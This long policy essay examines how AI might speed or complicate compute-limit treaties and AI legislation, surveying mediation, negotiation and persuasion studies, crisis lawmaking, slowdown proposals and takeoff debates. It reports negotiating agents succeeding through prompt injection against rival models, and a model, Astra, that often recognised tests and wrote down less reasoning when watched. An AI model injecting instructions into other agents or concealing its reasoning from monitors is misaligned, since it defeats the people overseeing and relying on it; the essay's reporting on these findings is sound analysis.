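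The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 it announced an AI system for writing and revising laws, which officials expected to speed up the legislative cycle by up to 70 percent (Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*). It is meant to link laws to court rulings, public services and public opinion, to find gaps, and to propose drafts for experts to review. In November 2026 the government was still developing the system and hoped to release it in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

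The UAE's 70 percent figure is an ambiguous target. A 30-month process would take 9 months if the government means to cut its length by 70 percent, but almost 18 if it means to raise its speed by 70 percent. The UAE also has no elected legislature that can block a law, so drafting probably takes up a larger share of the process there than it would in Washington. Pinsent Masons reports that, under the UAE's own principles, coherence and clarity come before "faster law".

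### Can AI find a compromise?

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the best-known experiment on AI mediation, which tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political issue. The system writes several statements that the group might share, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents the likely winner. The members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

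The study had 5,734 participants. In direct comparisons, they preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and they rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups became less divided after the mediation, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not.

The result is solid but modest, since 50 percent would mean no preference. The participants also had little to lose by agreeing, because they spoke only for themselves and the statement didn't bind anyone. A diplomat acts on instructions and may not be allowed to accept a compromise even when they know it would suit both countries. AI mediation would help most where two governments want a deal but haven't found the terms, and least with the commitment problem.

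AI can also bargain on a government's behalf. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents met in about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. Agents told to be warm reached deals more often but got less from those deals than colder agents did, while dominant agents got more.

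Some agents did well through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message so that the other side's model obeys them. Human diplomats don't have this weakness. Until a government was sure that a rival's message couldn't take control of its AI negotiator, people would have to check every exchange, which would use up much of the time saved.

An agent's training can also cause it to fail in new conditions. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a learning agent trained only on separate one-to-one negotiations made far fewer deals once rival agents competed for the same partners. A version trained against rivals avoided this problem but failed because the data it received in use differed from its training data. The one-to-one tests would not have revealed either fault. Governments could hardly test a treaty negotiator in realistic conditions, since there are no past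 compute treaties to practise on.

The closest thing to a test of AI in diplomacy comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which players make secret alliances and often betray them. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 games online and scored more than twice the human average. Unlike the Habermas Machine, Cicero had to persuade people whose interests conflicted with its own. But the game has fixed rules, and a bad deal in it has no consequences beyond losing.

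Preparing for talks looks like a safer use. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI that privately interviews each party about its preferences beforehand and leaves the joint session to a human. It can prepare any number of parties at once, which would help in talks among dozens of governments. The researchers compared it with a human mediator in a dispute between roommates. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tests how well AI mediates between cultures. It relies partly on an AI judge that rates whether a single remark fits a textbook definition of good mediation, so a model could score well on that measure without ever settling a dispute.

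### Automated inspectors

AI could make verification cheaper by comparing a data centre's records with its declared work, or by searching satellite images for undeclared sites. In Gan's illustrative model, a joint pause lasted much longer when monitoring was cheaper, so even a moderate saving could matter. AI might also help engineers design secure monitoring devices.

AI can't do the physical work. Governments would still have to manufacture the devices, install them and send people to inspect sites. Scher and colleagues note that START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

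Inspectors also need something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. No similar test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a stronger objection to limits on dangerous capabilities than to limits on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

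MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI delegates that could exchange secrets, report only the agreed terms and then forget everything else. An AI inspector could work the same way, examining a company's training code and telling the rival state only whether the company broke the rules. This would address the fear that inspections reveal too much. But both states would have to trust the AI and the computer it ran on, and it is hard to see how they could without secure hardware, which verification also needs and does not yet have.

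Better tools could also help cheats. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which looks for ways to enforce research limits like those in the draft treaty, acknowledges that such work could guide evaders. A state that ran the inspectors' AI on its own records could keep adjusting them until the AI flagged nothing.

### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

AI is already more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared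 with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell when claims were false.

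In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, so the effect extends beyond survey answers.

However, AI's persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders. A campaign against compute limits would therefore gain most from using AI shortly before a vote. It would also need to reach many voters. If one voter in twenty had such a conversation just before a referendum, average agreement would move by only about 0.6 points, even if voters were as attentive as paid participants.

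Legislators might be harder to persuade than the public, but knowing more about an issue gave participants only limited protection. AI's persuasive advantage over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively a lot.

Cheap persuasion could help both small campaign groups that want compute limits and the companies that oppose those limits. But the companies have an advantage because they build the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. AI companies have a greater stake in compute regulation than in most issues because it would restrict their own business.

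### Eighteen million fake comments

American agencies must let the public comment on proposed rules and respond to significant points. Automated campaigns abused this system long before modern AI. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software.

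Officials could group many of those comments because they repeated the same text. AI can make each comment different and add plausible technical arguments, any of which might be significant enough to need an answer. Agencies are responding by using AI to categorise comments, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). This may keep officials from being overwhelmed, but it gives opponents another ground to sue if the software overlooks an important objection.

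Opponents of a compute rule can delay it without winning the argument if the agency needs another year to answer thousands of objections submitted during the public comment period. A treaty has no such period, but the national rules that carry it out would.

### Whose adviser is it?

A government that uses AI to design compute limits will probably get the AI from a company those limits would restrict. The company could have trained the model to favour its interests, or the model could have picked up a bias that nobody intended, and officials have no reliable way to check for either. They could compare answers from several companies' models, but the companies share an interest in avoiding strict limits.

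Rival states have even less reason to trust each other's systems. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025), cited in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. The models differed in how readily they recommended escalation, and they often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the US and Britain. Those models are now old, but the finding shows that two delegations could get different advice about the same crisis just because they used different models. Each side could use its own AI and compare results on matters of fact, such as how many chips a site could hold, but agreeing on a shared AI mediator would be much harder.

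Governments without leading AI companies also risk losing access to the models they use. In June, Anthropic suspended two models because of American export controls. A foreign ministry that had relied on either one would have had to continue its negotiations without it.

### Would the tools arrive in time?

Companies have been adopting AI faster than governments. Anthropic says it automated about a quarter of its research and development within five months. The UAE government is unusually keen on AI, but it expects to release its AI lawmaking system more than a year and a half after announcing it. It also wants AI agents to take over half of government work within two years. The Insider reports that the House drafting office can't use the commercial AI tools that lobbyists and members' staff use.

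Treaty negotiators may get AI later than most officials because their work is secret. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Some of the delay comes from reasonable concern about leaks. Trying out a new model is also harder with a treaty than in a company, which can test the model on a small project and drop it if it fails.

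In the invented example, a delay in adopting AI could make governments miss the deadline. Suppose AI progresses at 15 points a year, so the agreement period lasts 24 months, and AI that can speed up the first three steps tenfold appears at 110 points, eight months in. If governments use it immediately, they finish in 23.7 months, about nine days before the period ends. If they take a year to adopt it, they will already have finished those steps by hand, and the whole process takes 30 months, six months too long. At 30 points a year, the agreement period lasts only 12 months. The tools arrive after four months, but even governments that adopt them immediately need about 20 months for the whole process.

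Governments can shorten the adoption delay before they know which model they will use. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend setting up secure systems, simplifying purchasing rules and training staff now. The US and China could also use their existing dialogue to test AI tools on a narrow subject, such as the wording of incident reports, and learn which results each side will trust. If they later signed something like the draft treaty, its cap would hold back new models, so their inspectors would depend largely on AI that existed before the agreement.

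## Is it better to agree early on thin evidence or late in a hurry?

AI may help governments work faster, but they still have to choose when to commit. Agreeing early means writing rules for systems nobody has seen, while waiting may mean writing them within weeks during a crisis. Past laws suggest that how quickly governments can correct a rule matters at least as much as when they first write it. That favours agreeing soon on measures that are easy to reverse, such as a register of chips, and drafting a cap on compute well before anyone applies it. Some researchers think even this would come too late unless AI development slows down first.

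### Too little knowledge, then too little power

David Collingridge described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee which effects will be harmful. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

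Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, so he advised governments to choose policies they could correct. A policy is easy to correct if its errors show up quickly, do little harm while they last and can be fixed quickly. A register of chips does well on all three counts, because if it proves unnecessary, owners have lost only the time they spent on forms. A cap on training does worse, because nobody sees the medicines that better AI would have found under a looser cap, and the first sign that a cap is too loose may be a dangerous model.

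The law professor Gary Marchant and his co-editors named a related difficulty "the pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011). Lawmakers write rules for a technology as it exists at the time, and legislatures, agencies and courts are too slow to keep those rules up to date. Marchant's suggested remedies include expiry dates, regular reviews and voluntary standards.

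Faster AI progress worsens the pacing problem, since AI changes more while governments prepare a law. Its effect on Collingridge's dilemma is less clear. Signs of danger would arrive sooner, and companies and public services might not yet depend on the most dangerous systems, because they adopt AI more slowly than developers improve it. Governments would then learn of the danger while they could still impose limits without much disruption, but they would have to act quickly.

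Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites Collingridge to explain why Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws until then. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take or how to test for them. It had seen the difficulty in its own safety policy. Under a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of the effort could go to things that turned out to matter little, while some of the biggest risks were left out. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy.

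By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing and a government power to block models. He also thought the measures governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology. If he is right about both, 2024 was too early for such a law and mid-2025 was about the right time. That left roughly a year to get the law right, which is less than Congress usually needs. His account also suits a company that would have had to obey the earlier rules.

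### Five weeks after WorldCom

The best-known critique of laws made in a crisis comes from finance. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and the telecoms company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud on 25 June 2002. Five weeks later, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which almost everyone in Congress had voted for.

Roberta Romano of Yale argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that several of the act's main rules, including fully independent audit committees and a ban on company loans to executives, were old proposals that their supporters had attached to a new crisis. Most of the research she reviewed suggested that these rules wouldn't help. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) she extended the argument to financial law in general, saying that lawmakers in a crisis know little about its causes,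 choose ready-made solutions and then find them very hard to repeal. She wanted such laws to expire unless Congress reviewed and renewed them, and wanted regulators to be able to grant exemptions.

Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance: How Wise Is the Received Wisdom?* (2007) that the evidence for the act was better than Romano said. John Coffee objected to her remedy in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that investors rarely organise because they are numerous and scattered, while financial companies lobby all the time. A crisis is one of the few occasions when investors can win. If the law then expires a few years later, the industry gets a second chance to defeat it when few people are paying attention.

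Congress spent little time on what became the act's most expensive requirement, yearly reports and audits of companies' internal controls. Regulators expected the reports to cost an average company about $91,000 a year. A survey of 217 companies put the first-year cost at about $4.4 million each. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the regulators left out auditors' fees and the survey covered large firms, but the estimate was clearly far too low. Regulators simplified the audits in 2007, and Congress exempted small companies from them in 2010, so correcting the mistake took between five and eight years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about 240-fold in the time it took to correct a compute law after five years.

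### A late addition to the AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The European Parliament added duties for the models behind such chatbots in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct. Negotiators settled the matter in December, in a final three-day round of talks.

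The negotiators had little time to work out what developers should do, so they left much of the detail to a code of practice. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The negotiators also chose the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when very few models had reached it. By April 2026, 28 months after the deal, the Commission still hadn't used its power to update the threshold. That power does little good if officials can't agree on a new one.

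Most of the rules that the EU had to postpone were ones it had written slowly. The duties for high-risk uses were in the 2021 draft and were due to apply from August 2026. The EU moved most of them back to December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The rushed duties for general-purpose models began on time. They were lighter and applied to only a few large companies, which probably mattered more than how long the EU had spent writing them.

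### Two American orders

President Biden's reporting threshold of October 2023 had the opposite weakness. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so the threshold was as easy to abolish as it was to create. The order set it at 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department defined a better one. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for regular reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

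The scheme ended before experience could show whether the number was right, so nobody corrected it. But even a short-lived rule can give later lawmakers a draft to copy. California put the same threshold into a statute later that year, and in June 2026 Trump arranged his own early access to powerful models.

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was much more hurried, coming the same week the company released Fable 5. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, officials gave no details of their security concern in the directive, and Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around one safeguard. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic.

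Haste seems to have made the order broader than the government intended, since a rule about foreigners led Anthropic to cut off Americans too. It also made the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and without published evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment. Two days before the order, the company had asked that the government be given power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The administration lifted the controls in less than three weeks, by far the fastest correction of the four.

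| Rule | Speed | Effect of haste | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 5 weeks from the WorldCom fraud to signature | Costs badly underestimated | Simpler audits after 5 years, exemptions after 8 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 1 year from ChatGPT to the deal | Details left for later | Threshold unchanged after 28 months |
| US reporting threshold | Executive order, no vote | No lasting legal basis | Abolished after less than 15 months |
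| US order on Anthropic models | Within a week of the model's release | Everyone lost access | Lifted in under 3 weeks |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but in these, executive orders were quick to make and undo, while legislation lasted and was slow to change. A compute treaty would need basic duties that survive a change of president and thresholds that can change faster than any statute in the table did.

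### Slow down now to be able to brake later?

Paul Christiano proposes to deal with the shortage of time by slowing AI development before governments are ready to control it. He helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that there is a high risk of AI taking control from humans within three years.

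Paul Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if nobody slows down, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). One reason is the surge of mathematical results that AI produced in October. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano thinks research on AI itself could see a similar surge, although it is messier and needs more compute.

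Christiano's argument about timing depends on what would happen if companies tried to stop later. Suppose a company trains a very powerful model, finds signs of danger and keeps the model to itself. AI companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing it. The thief would probably be less careful, and the first company would be in a close race and unable to wait. Christiano also doubts that today's methods of assessing risk would detect the danger in time. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and institutions that would make a later halt possible.

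The benefit of slowing down depends heavily on his forecast, as a rough calculation shows. One of the verification devices described earlier, a secure processor beside each chip, would take two to three years to develop and install. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in each year, there is a 64 percent chance that it arrives within two and a half years, before the device is ready. Halving the speed of progress would reduce that to 40 percent. If the yearly chance is only 5 percent, the same slowdown would cut that risk from 12 percent to 6, and many governments would consider that too small a gain to justify slowing down. Christiano himself says he has no quantitative model and that any such number is a subjective opinion.

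The main practical difficulty is that one country may not be able to slow down for long. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would use up the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated. They would probably lose less than this, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and would slow down somewhat too. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up in this way and that theft is the more serious danger. A pause could also leave a stock of unused chips that makes later progress more sudden.

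In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the think tank IFP would start with measures that make a slowdown possible and would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They were responding to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues instead for slowing down immediately to allow time to build verification, independent testing and crisis procedures. The disagreement is mostly about whether the tools can be ready in time at the present pace.

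### An extra year or two

Amodei also wants to slow down, but by less. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers would use the time to study current models and make them safer. Since laws take time, he wanted companies to agree on standards while governments worked on legislation.

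His plan for China is harder to fit into that schedule. He opposes a slowdown that would let Chinese companies catch up, and argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits. But in June he had written that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if current trends continued for only a year or two. Adding the extra year or two makes that two to four years, so the most powerful systems could arrive before the wider lead had helped the two countries agree on limits. Bargaining theory also suggests that China might refuse terms from a rival that was deliberately pulling ahead.

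He does propose some agreements that could start sooner, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and mandatory tests before release. A joint "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI could follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because nobody could easily verify it.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a second essay proposing a more specific speed limit for US law. Under the proposal, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted a trial waiting period of 14 days and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

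Suppose each new model takes 90 days to develop with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait would slow the cycle by about 13 percent, a 60-day wait by 40 percent, and a 90-day wait by half. The wait would matter more as AI research accelerated. If automation cut the 90 days to 30, a company with no waiting period would finish each cycle three times as fast, but with a 90-day wait each cycle would take 120 days. The company could complete at most about four cycles a year with that wait, however fast its AI worked.

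Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI still calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He would be right if each new model brought a much bigger improvement than the last, or if companies kept improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI likes many of the ideas but doubts Anthropic's commitment to them. The only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm were imminent.

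### A month to write the rules

Forethought, a research group that studies how society could manage very rapid AI progress, has published a plan on the Effective Altruism Forum to set in advance when negotiations would start. Its author presents it as unfinished. Under the plan, the United States would promise now to pause frontier development for one month once AI reaches a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. It would hold a convention during that month, and other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

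The threshold would have to come before AI was very dangerous or any country was far ahead of the rest, but late enough that politicians could see what was happening and AI could help them with the work. A panel of experts would make the decision, using test results, investment and economic growth as guidelines. The convention would then draft treaties on subjects including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds.

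A fixed date would give politicians and campaigners something to prepare for, and a month might matter little to the US if its lead were much longer than that. The author considers regulating each of these subjects as soon as possible an especially strong alternative. He prefers to wait because governments would then know more, have better AI to advise them and find more people willing to act.

A month is very short for that agenda. The author compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, but delegates in San Francisco needed two months to finish the UN Charter in 1945, and the great powers had written most of it the year before. Experts drafted the Chernobyl notification convention in under four weeks, but it required very little. A month could be enough only if delegates arrived with nearly complete texts. The author expects much of the drafting to happen beforehand, as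 it often does for national constitutions, and acknowledges that the convention could run longer.

The plan also depends on how quickly AI improves after the threshold. If it improved enormously within weeks, the convention would meet too late, and if it took many years, governments could use their ordinary procedures. The author thinks a takeoff lasting months or a few years is most likely. A critic on the forum warned that governments might neglect the gradual dangers of AI while waiting for an explosion that never came, or make generous promises because they did not expect to have to keep them.

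### Sign now, apply later

Under a conditional treaty, governments accept duties now that apply only after a trigger, such as a test result or a training run above a set size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a version in which developers above a compute threshold must accept audits, and a network of government institutes can pause a project if the risk is unacceptable. A related approach, the framework treaty, sets up an organisation and general duties and leaves specific limits for later.

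Agreeing in advance could save governments much of the time they would otherwise need in a crisis. In the invented example, if a conditional treaty cut the remaining work from two and a half years to six months, governments could succeed at any speed between about 3.3 and 60 points a year, instead of only between 6 and 12. They might also find it easier to sign before they were alarmed, because the expensive duties would not yet apply.

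The record of framework treaties is mixed. Governments signed one on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed on the first cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 they replaced its planned 50% cut in the main chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. A two-thirds majority could tighten existing limits for every member. The 1992 climate convention was also a framework treaty, but its first binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005. Industry had substitutes for many of the ozone-depleting chemicals but none as cheap for fossil fuels. AI companies don't currently have a substitute for large training runs.

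Adjustable thresholds would let a treaty keep up with better training methods. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a domestic version that Anthropic proposed in June. Its duties would begin at 10^25 FLOP for companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. Officials would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with capability tests. If methods improved tenfold a year, the threshold could become up to ten times too loose between yearly reviews. Quarterly reviews would keep the error below a factor of two.

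Treaty members could avoid arguing over the threshold at every review by making it fall automatically. Suppose they cut it fivefold each year. After two years it would be 2.8 times too strict if methods had improved 3x a year, and 4 times too loose if they had improved 10x a year. A fixed threshold would be 9 times too loose in the first case and 100 times too loose in the second. Members would then have to agree only on corrections to the schedule, and the rule would keep working even if they couldn't agree on those.

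An early agreement may also lock in the wrong measures. An article in Lawfare warns that many bills treat AI as a static technology and that their definitions may not fit future models. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that a weak law can be as harmful as none, because it makes the industry look well regulated. Its example is Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and relied on optional audits, although many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology.

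Their objection is strongest against a law that prevents stricter ones. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that federal AI law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Zvi strongly supports this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A treaty could likewise let any member adopt lower thresholds at home. Politicians could still point to a weak treaty as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

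### Disputed triggers

A trigger based on compute is easy to check but becomes less accurate as methods improve. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities measures what governments care about, but people can dispute it. Nathan Lambert argues in *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion with Schneider and Sun, that nobody can measure the frontier. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for extra caution, but they share no benchmark.

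The first signs of automated research show how such an argument might go. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). One expert on Forethought's panel could call that the start of an intelligence explosion, and another could reply that METR also found that AI still couldn't make the most important contributions by itself. Neither could check all the evidence, because Anthropic had withheld much of it, partly to avoid helping competitors speed up.

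Safety tests may also become less informative just when a decision depends on them. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and the company released it. OpenAI's safety rules also allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. A treaty with such a clause would be weakest in a close race.

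Giving the decision to experts helps only if governments then act on it. The World Health Organization's emergency committee was divided over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the organisation declared an international emergency a week later. Many governments did little until March. The EU had a clear limit on budget deficits, 3 percent of national income. France and Germany plainly exceeded it, but in November 2003 their fellow governments suspended the disciplinary procedure against them.

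The default during a dispute may therefore matter more than the wording of the trigger. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so Iran's allies could not veto their return. When the US tried to use this process in 2020, most Council members said the US had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, less than two months before the option expired, and the UN restored the sanctions in September over Russian and Chinese objections.

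A compute treaty could use the same design, with a cap that took effect automatically after a warning unless both the US and China voted to suspend it. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, emergency changes lapse unless the Executive Council approves them. An automatic cap would better protect against deadlock, but it would also let one country stop the other's AI industry with a false alarm. Both countries might accept that risk if the halt affected their industries equally and ended after a month or two.

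### Emergency powers that stay

Governments often keep powers they adopted for a crisis. Congress set many of the surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in 2006. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. The order on Anthropic's models ended within weeks, but it affected a rich company and a product that the company said hundreds of millions of people could use. An order against a small laboratory might have lasted much longer.

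An expiry date limits this danger only if renewal takes some effort. Congress could require a new vote, published evidence and a judge's review for every extension of a ban on training. But Coffee's objection applies here too. The industry would lobby hardest at each renewal, and compute limits might lapse just as cheaper training made them more necessary. Congress could make a register of chips permanent and have emergency bans expire quickly.

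How long a rule lasts also has to suit how fast the technology changes. In 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was advancing so fast, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The same reasoning counts against fixing a compute cap for ten years. Even if methods became only three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 59,000-fold in that time.

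## Do short AI timelines make governance easier or harder?

People who want to slow AI down assume that governments would make good use of the extra time. Others would prefer very capable AI to arrive soon, while few companies can build it and the world has relatively few chips to run it on. Most people on both sides want a slow takeoff. They disagree about whether short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, and about how much governments would achieve if they had more years before it began.

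### How much politics fits into a takeoff?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long AI needs to get from human level to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days.

Bostrom argues that a slow takeoff would give governments time to negotiate treaties, design ways to enforce them and try several approaches in turn. In a moderate takeoff, governments could use existing institutions but would have little time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, the outcome would depend entirely on preparations people had already made.

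The moderate case matters most for compute regulation, because many current forecasts put takeoff at months or a few years. Two years would have been long enough to negotiate the convention on nuclear accident notification that followed Chernobyl. But governments that entered a two-year takeoff without a draft agreement, a chip register or trained inspectors would have to work much faster than the negotiators of any past treaty with inspections.

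Bostrom's model of takeoff speed is a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the human and machine effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. If AI supplies most of the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, AI improves exponentially. As the policy researcher Miles Brundage says in his review, Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but wanted readers to take faster ones seriously. In *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader found the case for a fast takeoff weak, partly because any spare hardware had probably been used up already and could give AI only a single boost.

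These considerations don't settle when AI should arrive. Haggstrom noted in *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (2014) that Bostrom's book treats whether faster or slower progress is safer as a complicated question. A longer wait gives people more time to prepare for superintelligence, but it also exposes them for longer to other dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics.

Bostrom has since put more weight on the cost of waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. If launching it immediately carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

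(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. That formula compares only launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, many versions of the model favour moving quickly to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than humans) and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it leaves out the loss of all future generations. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper also barely discusses whether governments could agree to the pause. Rivals would have to stop just when a secret lead was most valuable, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Verification would have to be ready when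 the pause began, so work on it would have to start years earlier.

### Altman's case for soon but slow

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. He thought the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased their compute, and that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

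Altman described four possibilities, combining short or long timelines with a slow or fast takeoff. He said many at OpenAI considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. Shorter timelines seemed to him "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because of a smaller compute overhang.

The essay doesn't explain much further. The fullest defence comes from two outsiders, Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz. In 2023 they wrote *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* to make the best case for a view that neither fully held. They concede that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, but argue that the two are unlikely to occur together.

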